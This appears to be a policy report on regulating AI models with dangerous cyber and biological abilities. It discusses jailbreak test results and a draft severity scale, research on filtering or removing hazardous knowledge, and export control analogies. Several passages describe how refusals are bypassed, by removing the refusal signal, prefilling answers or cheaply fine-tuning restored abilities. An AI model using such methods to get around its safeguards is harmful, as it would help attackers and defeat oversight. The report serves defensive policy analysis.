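Fable 5's very low cybersecurity rate is consistent with the new classifiers working, but they don't cover most of the other categories, such as insults and financial fraud. Part of the overall difference also arises because Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the strongest kind of attack succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Refusing to answer does protect the public, but a company could improve its score on such a test simply by making its product refuse more.

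The result for Fable 5.1 suggests that a newer version is not necessarily safer. Franco used a different attacking model against it, so the size of the decline is uncertain, and humans have checked only small samples of the judges' verdicts. Even so, a regulator would be unwise to apply one version's test results to the next. All of these tests also concern one company's models, so they are weak evidence of how well a rival's safeguards would hold.

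### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

"Someone jailbroke Fable 5" could describe a nuisance or an emergency. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unblock.

A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the safety margin. The homework tutor might point out a simple flaw in some code, which its classifier would normally stop it from doing. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, such as writing an exploit for one type of flaw. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, so the same method would get the tutor to scout a hospital's network, break in and write the ransomware. A real attack usually needs many steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak has to find another way to do each of the other steps.

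How a jailbreak is classed depends on which tasks count. At launch, Anthropic claimed that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model acts on its own. AISI's early method got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but only one at a time. That is a modest result if the worry is an AI system carrying out an attack alone, but a more serious one if it is a capable person who needs expert advice and will do the rest by hand.

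Outsiders and the company can also disagree about what happened. After one researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. Such claims are harder to settle without the company's logs when a product switches between models. The dispute that led to the June export control order was partly about severity, since Anthropic regarded the reported jailbreak as minor.

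### A draft scale for severity

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the company's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

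The scale adds up scores on four axes. Suppose a researcher gets the homework tutor to write working exploits for one type of flaw found in many hospital booking systems. No other public model can exploit this type of flaw. Each exploit takes a skilled prompter most of a day. The researcher spent three months finding the method and has told only the company. The table rates this case on the day of the report and at two later points.

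| Axis | What it measures | Day of the report | After someone posts the method online | After a free model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | Low | Low | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Low | Low | Not needed |
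| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Zero | Full score | Not needed |

On the first day, the case should score well below critical. The calculated level is a minimum, though, and a scorer may raise it if, for instance, the flaw is new, hard to find and present in widely used software. Publication would then raise the score. Once a free model can write the same exploits, the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the case drops to CJS-0, although the tutor has behaved the same way throughout.

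This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because there is little point in rushing to block something anyone can get elsewhere. But it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. If every company's models became able to write exploits, jailbreaks that unblocked this ability would score close to zero on all of them, even though hospitals would be in more danger than before.

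The score also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is very different in a customer service chatbot than in a model that controls live infrastructure. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (the CVSS of the title), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by those scores, although research found that ranking flaws by severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one based on more of the circumstances. A regulator could sensibly use a jailbreak score to decide which reports to investigate first, but basing a legal duty on the score alone would repeat the mistake made with software flaws.

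The draft doesn't say who does the scoring. The developer has the logs and can reproduce the jailbreak, but it has an interest in a low score. Capability gain is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic based its case for calling the June jailbreak minor on this comparison, which it ran itself. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an existing standards group, such as the software security non-profit OWASP, own the framework. For individual cases, a government tester such as AISI seems better placed, since it already tests models from several companies and could run the same task on each. The developer could propose a score with its evidence, and the tester could raise that score.

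Companies have begun to use the scale's terms. The September system card says Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether it found any at the level below. The scale covers only hacking, so a regulator would have no comparable scale for a jailbreak that unblocked help with a biological weapon.

### Watching, patching and withdrawing

Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible" and that it expects its hacking classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Resilient Cyber cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show that a successful prompt is easy to find, and Anthropic's stated aim is to make finding one so slow and expensive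 that the company can notice and respond first.

A few days' delay helps only because the provider can use the time to respond. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the company's servers, where staff can look for patterns across many requests. If staff find a method that works, they can block it for every user at once. After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The change took less than three weeks. Each update can also force attackers to redo their work, as Trajectory Labs found when it spent five days adapting its method to the launch version. As a last resort, the provider can switch the model off, as Anthropic did for all users in June.

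None of this works against a downloaded copy, so for open weights a regulator has to get the decision right before release. With a hosted product, the regulator can also impose continuing duties, such as keeping logs, reporting serious jailbreaks, fixing them within a set time and retesting each new version.

These advantages last only as long as the weights stay on the company's servers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Some ability can also leak through the model's outputs. A January 2026 experiment found that a guarded model's harmless outputs could raise an open model's dangerous ability, closing about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted leading model.

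## Can a dangerous ability be removed for good?

No method has yet permanently removed a dangerous ability from a model whose weights an attacker can retrain. Keeping dangerous material out of the main training run makes an ability much harder to restore than ordinary unlearning does, since a few dozen training steps can largely reverse unlearning. But researchers who kept retraining such models have usually restored the ability, in one case for less than $80 of computing. The methods are still worth a regulator's attention because they differ greatly in how much retraining they withstand, and a developer can measure this before release.

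### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and withheld weapons-related biology from some of them. Their filter began with a keyword search that passed any document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier checked the rest, so a leaflet about covering your cough could stay even if it mentioned pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main run.

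The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests. On the WMDP biology questions they did no better than guessing, at least when they weren't shown the four answer options. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 biology documents. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times as long as models with only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing biology knowledge. A firm that retrained a tutor built on a filtered model to teach long division would therefore be unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

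Filtering can also work on single words instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and hid individual medical tokens from models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. Models can evidently learn from small scraps of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

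Filters also remove harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection held 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would catch 980 of them and also flag about 1,250 harmless ones. Loosening the filter to keep more of the harmless documents lets more hazardous ones through. Rathi and Radford reply that even a poor classifier can work if the developer sets it to remove more and has enough computing power to make up for the lost text.

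### Training against the material

A developer can also use the dangerous documents that filtering discards. Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), which again used medicine as the stand-in, first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step on the most medical of the removed documents with the usual adjustment reversed, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary training that followed each reversed step probably helped limit the damage to other subjects.

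The largest model had about 1 billion weights. After filtering alone, fine-tuning it on 100,000 tokens of medical papers made it as good as an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. With suppression added, this took 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times as many. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, adding suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. The suppressed model also lost some knowledge of biology, but not much more than it did with filtering alone.

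These are tiny amounts of text in absolute terms. Roughly, 0.10 million tokens is one novel and 2.09 million is twenty. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. They aim to make the ability harder to recover, and on that measure the result is impressive, but needing twenty times as much text does not make the removal permanent when the starting amount is so small.

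### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering a model's training data keeps the knowledge from everyone, including vetted laboratories that need it. Gradient routing is meant to avoid this. Normally, any training example can change any of a model's weights. With gradient routing, the developer uses each example's subject to decide which weights it can change. Virology papers, for instance, mainly change a set of weights reserved for virology, so most of that knowledge collects there, where the developer can later delete it.

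Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, routing biology knowledge into reserved weights that they then deleted. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost performance, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Strict filtering of the training data was equally resistant, but it also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The routed model needed about 6% more computing to learn the same amount of general knowledge.

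Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the "off switch" research that Anthropic carried out with the company AE Studio. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each subject to every layer of the network. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject at all seven model sizes tested, up to 5 billion weights.

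GRAM also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training text. The filter couldn't remove unlabelled text, so the filtered model ended up as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. GRAM reached only the level of an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think GRAM did better because a module that has started to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

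The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with more tokens to recover part of the ability. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is unsure whether it ever will.

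A regulator would also need to check whether the company had deleted a module or only switched it off. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution from zero back to one fully restored the model's ability in that module's subject. If a company released the homework tutor's weights with the virology module off but still in the file, anyone who downloaded the tutor could turn the module back on. Even after a proper deletion, the full version would probably remain on the company's servers, where someone could steal it.

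### Changing a model that already exists

All of these methods require the developer to decide what to exclude before the main training run. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in the finished model would much rather remove it than retrain from scratch.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods could permanently remove an ability from a model. They used public models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and harmless targets such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. No method met all three requirements, which were to remove the target, survive an attack and leave neighbouring skills intact.

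In the Perl experiments, researchers tried to stop Qwen3-8B from writing working Perl without reducing its success in Python or Bash, two other programming languages, by more than 10 percentage points. When they edited all 36 layers, the skill declined slowly, then collapsed. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no time to stop before other skills suffered. Edits to a single layer were gentler and stopped cleanly in all five runs, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost skill each time.

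The tests on facts showed that an inspector could easily be fooled into thinking a model had lost knowledge it still had. After the deepest edits, some models became much worse at picking the right completion of a geography statement. But when they were asked whether each candidate completion was correct, they were still more likely to say yes to the true one than to any other, on every fact tested.

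Another approach is to leave the knowledge in place and harden the model against tampering. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs those activations to provoke bad answers, then trains the model to behave well anyway. O'Brien and colleagues tested both, and both failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on harmless text. They did not test TAR, a well-known tamper-resistance method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. They considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent.

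Many of these defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model something new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a pre-trained model already contains plenty of harmful knowledge. They tried two existing attacks that need no training. One removes the internal signal behind refusals, and the other supplies the opening words of a helpful answer for the model to continue. On models with these defences, they raised the attack success rate from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%.

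Proud and Fram found a similar weakness. They trained models to keep refusing even when someone removed the refusal signal, and the models still refused at least 88% of the time under that attack. But eight steps of ordinary fine-tuning cut refusals to 20% or less in all of them. A developer's report that a model resists one kind of attack is therefore little evidence that it resists others.

### Information supplied in the prompt

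A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a layperson would find hard unaided but trivial with the abstract of the right scientific paper. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A pupil could likewise paste a paper into the homework tutor, and a tutor with web search might find the paper on its own.

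Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, which an attacker with the weights can do.

In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues offer two replies. First, the developer of a hosted model can monitor users' prompts and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Second, a model that must process millions of tokens of virology before it can help is at least slower and more expensive to misuse than one that already has that knowledge. Only the second applies to a downloaded copy, since nobody is monitoring it.

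The test with abstracts is also easy, because each abstract contained the answer. It doesn't show that a filtered model could assemble a working laboratory method from a hundred papers that each supply a fragment. Filtering probably still gives some protection in that case, though less as models get better at searching and reading long documents.

### How far the results carry

The studies disagree wildly about how much retraining it takes to undo filtering:

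| Study | Largest model attacked | What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Weapons-related biology | Test questions | Resisted up to 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | Predicting biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |

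Much of the difference probably comes from the subject and the measure. Medical information is common across the web, so a model trained without the most medical documents can still know a good deal of medicine. Detailed knowledge of virology depends on a narrower set of papers. A claim that a model "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little unless the developer also states what the attacker was trying to recover.

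Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for the whole *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They argue that good training data will become the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute.

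This argument is reasonable for weapons knowledge that exists only in experts' heads, but weaker when the data is already available. Researchers can register for access to the documents used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and once someone has compiled a dataset, others can copy it.

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK's AISI, several universities and other institutions, studied a case in which the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of words and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their makers typically release the weights, and the makers of some leading biological models have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution. The team trained its own models without viral proteins, which made them worse at predicting viral protein sequences and, in the two largest models, the effects of viral mutations. Fine-tuning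 on the missing sequences restored both abilities. In the most expensive case, getting the largest model, with 3 billion weights, to predict the sequences as well as an unfiltered one took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

The filter had also worked unevenly. It did most of its damage to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about the influenza family barely changed. A regulator who saw only the average might assume the filter had covered every virus.

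Proponents' best answer to these problems is that filtering seems to work better on larger models. In several of these studies, larger models lost more of the filtered subject relative to unfiltered models of the same size, and Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring it took more resources in larger models. The trend is encouraging, but the largest filtered model in any of the studies had 6.9 billion weights, and Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many. Nobody has published this kind of attack on a filtered model of that size. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a few hazardous documents that slip through a filter could matter more.

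### Hacking may have no separate data to remove

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it suppressed virology knowledge in their experiments but, in other studies, has not reliably stopped models from being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. Hacking doesn't fit this pattern very well, because it draws on the same general coding skill that the tutor uses to help a fourteen-year-old fix a broken game.

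GRAM has a cybersecurity module, but it learned from research papers, while the general part of the network learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module removes much of what the model learned from those papers. Roland and colleagues measured this by how well the model predicted such papers, so their results don't show whether the model would also lose the ability to write an exploit.

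The programming experiments are somewhat encouraging. GRAM isolated Lisp, which the researchers had kept out of the general training data, but Proud and Fram could not cleanly remove Perl from a finished model. Proud and Fram now plan to try routing during training. They also suggest attacking the connections between the steps of a dangerous task, since each step alone may be harmless and useful. This might suit hacking, where the danger often lies in completing a long sequence, but they have not tested it.

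For now, a developer that says it has removed a model's hacking ability should have to show that the model still can't write working exploits or complete full attack exercises after a serious attempt to restore the ability through fine-tuning. A low score on questions about computer security would not be enough.

### What a regulator could say about one version

Anthropic argued in July 2026 that testing before release should determine whether an open-weight model is too risky, and it named modular training as a promising safeguard. Testing could support a limited finding, such as that a particular model file stayed below a stated score on a virology test after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with no papers in the prompt. That result would not show that the model is incapable of helping with a virus, or that the same maker's other versions are equally limited.

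The finding should cover the exact file the company releases. Developers often train a model at one numerical precision and then round its weights to save space, which can erase small changes. When Proud and Fram tried some gentle unlearning methods, the reduction in the target skill was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. If an inspector tests the training version, the ability could look more thoroughly suppressed than it is in the copy people download.

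How long the finding stays useful depends more on events than on elapsed time. It no longer applies once the developer changes the weights, restores a module or gives the model a new search tool. It also loses much of its value when someone publishes a suitable training set, finds a cheaper attack or posts a retrained copy. None of these studies repeated its attacks over several years, so any fixed term, such as twelve months, would be a guess.

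The company can withdraw a hosted tutor that fails a later test, but it cannot recall copies of a downloadable one. Before the release of a downloadable tutor, the regulator therefore has to ask how easy it might become to recover the dangerous ability during the years people will still be using the file. The present experiments give little basis for an answer.

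## How do export control lists treat consumer goods with dangerous uses?

Export control lists describe goods by their technical features, so they often cover ordinary products that share a feature with military equipment. Governments then write exclusions for most of these products. Some encryption exclusions depend on how hard it is for a user to change or unlock a function, which is very close to the problem with the homework tutor. By that standard, the hosted tutor (form A) would probably qualify for an exclusion and the downloadable one (form C) would not.

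### How a list works

A list-based control requires an export licence for anything that matches a technical description. The EU's current list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), contains about 250 pages of these descriptions. For example, it covers digital computers whose calculating speed under a set formula exceeds 70 trillion operations a second. It covers a quantum computer with 34 working qubits (its basic computing units) only if the average error rate on a standard operation is 1 in 10,000 or lower, but it covers one with 2,000 qubits whatever the error rate.

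An exporter can check these figures without knowing anything about the customer. If a weather service and a missile laboratory order the same computer, they are buying the same listed item, and whether the exporter needs a licence depends mainly on where the computer is going. The buyer's plans may affect whether officials grant the licence, and separate controls based on use can cover unlisted goods.

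Governments draw up many of the entries on these lists together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group, made up of 42 countries and the EU, does the same for materials and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Each member then writes the entries into its own law. Agreement can be slow because a single Wassenaar member can block a change. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a Russian veto stopped several additions, and a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on those items anyway.

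### How ordinary encryption gets off the list

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The EU list covers many products that encrypt data with a key longer than 56 bits, and ordinary phones and laptops use much longer keys. Without exclusions, a shop that posted phones abroad could need an export licence.

One exclusion depends on a product's primary function. In December 2009, the Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling many products in which encryption is only ancillary, according to *Identifying Encryption Items* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods. The main encryption entry in today's EU text covers communication and networking systems, and products whose primary function is information security, computing or data storage. It does not cover most other products.

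A product with some other main purpose can still be on the list if a built-in component does the encrypting and would be on the list if sold separately. BIS gives the example of a car with a built-in mobile phone. The phone is a consumer model that qualifies for its own exclusion, so it doesn't bring the car onto the list. A car with a more sensitive device inside might be on the list.

The phone itself is excluded under the mass-market rule, which the EU list calls the Cryptography Note. The rule exempts products that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help, provided that the maker gives the authorities technical details when they need them and "the cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user". A phone can meet this last condition if its owner can use the built-in encryption but can't readily replace it. Officials may also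 consider the price, the typical customer and the skill needed to use the product. The note does not define "easily" in hours, money or expertise.

In the United States, meeting these conditions moves a product to a less restrictive entry. According to BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, the product then needs no licence for most destinations, but some makers must send BIS an annual report or ask it to classify the product first. Some digital forensics tools and network infrastructure cannot use the mass-market rule even if they are widely sold in shops, evidently because US officials consider their functions too sensitive.

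The dormant-encryption rule deals with equipment whose strong built-in encryption is switched off until the customer gets a key. The main entry in the EU list covers such encryption unless it can be switched on only through secure activation. The manufacturer must build the activation mechanism and tie it to one unit or one customer, for example with a licence key based on a serial number. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* confirms that if the mechanism is not secure, the item remains controlled even while its encryption is off.

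The EU list also covers the activation key. A maker may therefore be able to ship a locked device without a licence but need one to send the customer the key. The authorities can demand enough detail to check whether the encryption works without the key.

### Diluted chemicals and disabled guns

Chemical export controls also cover substances used in ordinary products. The first item in the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) of chemical weapons precursors is thiodiglycol. It is used to make sulphur mustard, a blister agent, but it is also a common solvent in inks, according to Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT. Another listed chemical, dimethyl methylphosphonate, is both a nerve agent precursor and a flame retardant.

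These chemicals are easy to identify because each has a structural formula, and the EU list covers the substance under any name. Deciding how to treat the many products that contain some of it is harder.

One approach is to set a concentration threshold. Kansas State University's *ECCN 1C350* reproduces the US entry for a group of precursors, which covers a mixture only if one of them makes up at least 30% of its weight. A 100-kilogram drum would therefore fall under this entry if it contained 30 kilograms of thiodiglycol, but not if it contained 29. The US Commerce Department raised the threshold from 25% when the Australia Group changed its policy.

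Some export control lists also exempt goods based on how they are packaged. The EU's precursor entry leaves out consumer goods packaged for retail sale for personal use. The United States controls liquid pepper but exempts individual containers of 3 ounces (about 85 grams) or less. US rules also usually let companies send medical and food-testing kits containing small amounts of certain precursors to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention without a licence.

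These exclusions make sense because quantity matters with chemicals. Someone who wanted a useful amount of a precursor from retail bottles would have to buy a great many and then separate out the ingredient. A homework tutor lacks this protection because, even if hacking is a tiny share of what its model can do, a single downloaded copy contains the whole ability.

Gun controls offer a closer comparison for a dangerous ability that a maker says it has removed. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) excludes firearms that have been deactivated and marked to set technical standards, which are meant to make them "irreversibly inoperable". A trigger lock would not be enough, and refusal training is much more like a trigger lock than deactivation. No known method permanently removes an ability from a model that an attacker can retrain, so a regulator could not yet write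 an equivalent standard for downloadable models.

### The PlayStation 2

In March 2000 Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan at 39,800 yen, and the Japanese government put it under export control. A trade ministry official confirmed the control in *Sony* (2000), a Reuters story by Chang. The ministry had designated the console and its 8-megabyte memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons" because their components could be used in devices such as missile guidance systems.

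The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, which relied partly on Japanese newspapers, reported that parts of the console could process high-quality images as quickly as a small supercomputer. Missile guidance often needs the same ability, because a camera on the missile sends pictures to an operator who steers it. Japanese law required a licence for shipments of such goods worth more than about 50,000 yen. One console was below that limit, but two cost 79,600 yen, so anyone taking two out of the country needed permission. Violators faced up to five years in prison.

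Reports differ on the ministry's reasons. Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, wrote that the ministry controlled the console in March because of its encryption and added its concern about weapons components in April. On either account, the console was listed even though people bought it to play games.

The control barely affected Sony, which already had permission to export to the United States and Europe. Its officials described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork. The ministry soon simplified the procedure, although the console had not changed. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product".

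The control let a traveller take one console abroad and gave the ministry a chance to look at bulk shipments, which a government worried about someone harvesting components might reasonably want. It had an obvious gap, though, because the export rules did not restrict who could buy consoles inside Japan, where Sony had sold 1.4 million by mid-April.

The technical standard was also likely to become outdated. Sony's spokesman predicted that competitors would catch up and the government would have to review its rules. An AI threshold set just below today's best models would become outdated too. Within a few years it could cover cheap educational products, while the most dangerous models would be far above it.

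### What would an AI entry measure?

No entry on the current EU list clearly fits the tutor. The entry for "neural computers" covers specialised hardware. Another covers software "specially designed or modified" to create, control or deliver intrusion software, which gets around a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A general model that learned hacking along with many other skills was probably not specially designed for that purpose. A security tool fine-tuned to write exploits would come much closer to fitting this entry, even if it started from the same base model as the tutor.

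Regulators could instead list models by what they can do, but they have no agreed unit for measuring dangerous abilities. On Anthropic's Firefox test, a limit of 50% would separate Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards (88.4%) from Claude Opus 4.8 (8.8%). But scores also depend on how testers elicit the ability, so an exporter and a regulator are much more likely to disagree in good faith about whether a model exceeds the limit than about the weight of a chemical in a drum.

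Criteria that are easier to check tend to be poor measures of danger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, which are mostly weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a March 2024 comment to the US government, points out that the biological design model Evo had only 7 billion. A small specialist model can be more relevant to making a virus than a much larger chatbot. A 2025 US attempt to put model weights on the export control list based on the computing used to train them had a similar weakness.

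The Johns Hopkins centre thought narrowly targeted export controls might eventually be justified for open models with dangerous biological abilities. It did not recommend imposing them at the time, and it left open which abilities should count.

The executive order also included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. Like the mass-market rule for encryption, this wording had the advantage of accounting for what people could do to a product after they got it, but it also had the same problem with the word "easily".

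### Could a user easily change the tutor?

In form A, the pupil can change only the prompt. Even specialists made only limited progress against Fable 5 by prompting around the time of its launch, so a fourteen-year-old could not easily unlock much. Form A would therefore probably meet the mass-market rule's condition about changes by the user. The rest of the rule fits form A poorly because it assumes that buyers install the product, whereas the tutor's model stays on the company's servers.

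That verdict could change. If a specialist published a working jailbreak, the pupil could paste it in, and a change that had taken an expert days would take seconds. The tutor would then fail the test until the developer blocked the method for everyone. An encryption product can also turn out to have a flaw, but a hosted AI product is likely to switch between passing and failing more often. If regulators used this test, they would also have to require developers to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

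Form A would do worse under the dormant-encryption rule, which excludes dormant encryption from control only if secure activation is the only way to switch it on. Anthropic's practice of unlocking more of the same model for vetted Mythos 5 customers looks rather like a licence key, but a jailbreak can switch on a model's ability without the company's permission, and even Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak. Read literally, the rule would probably exclude no current hosted model with a dangerous ability behind its safeguards. The mass-market standard is more realistic because it requires only that the change be difficult.

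Form C would fail if its dangerous ability were only suppressed. The Johns Hopkins centre cites researchers who removed Llama-2-70B's safeguards against virology questions for $200 of computing. Most pupils would not know how to do this, but they could download a copy that someone else had retrained. A regulator should therefore judge form C by how hard the change is for the most capable person likely to share the result, not for the typical customer.

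A downloadable tutor would have a better case if its model had never learned the dangerous material, but a user could quickly start fine-tuning it on what was left out. Evo's makers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. This did not show that Evo had become dangerous, since these viruses are common tools in gene therapy.

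To decide such a case, a regulator would have to replace "easily" with a measurable standard, such as a limit on what a model can do after fine-tuning with a stated budget and dataset. As under the mass-market rule, it could also require companies to hand over technical details on request, including the results of their own fine-tuning attacks.

Even a good definition would not solve the problem of copying. A console maker must build and ship every machine it exports, and customs officers can stop the shipments, but a thousand copies of form C cost almost nothing after the first. Under the mass-market rule, wide retail availability also counts in a product's favour, yet it is much of the danger when the product is a downloadable model with a recoverable dangerous ability. A regulator who borrowed the rule for AI should keep the condition about changes by the user and drop the presumption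 that a product sold to everyone is less of a concern.

The rules for product updates would also need adjusting. BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017) explains that even products BIS must classify need a new classification only when their encryption, or another technical feature that affects the exemption, changes. Ordinary patches and upgrades do not require one. This works because a maker usually knows whether an update changes the encryption. But a firm that fine-tunes an AI tutor on long division may unintentionally weaken its refusals, so a regulator could not let the firm skip a new test just because the update was about arithmetic.

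## How do end-use and catch-all controls work?

An end-use control requires an export licence because of what someone will do with an item, or because of who that person is. A catch-all control is an end-use control that also covers items that aren't on any control list, so in principle it could cover an AI homework tutor. Both usually apply only if the exporter knows of a particular dangerous use or a government has pointed one out. A company that sells to millions of strangers rarely has that knowledge.

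Lawyers often call any control of this kind a catch-all, but the difference between end-use and catch-all controls matters for AI products because most of them are not on any control list. An end-use control that covers only listed items does not apply to an unlisted product like the tutor, whatever a customer plans to do with it.

### The American rules

US end-use controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to goods, software and technology in the United States, to American products anywhere, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

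The rules on weapons of mass destruction are true catch-alls. Under the nuclear rule, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Title 15*, a company needs a licence to export any item if it knows that the item will be used "directly or indirectly" in certain nuclear activities. For example, a manufacturer could send an unlisted vacuum pump to a foreign dairy without a licence, but would need one after learning that the dairy planned to pass the pump to a uranium enrichment plant. The rule exempts exports to some friendly countries. Similar rules cover missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

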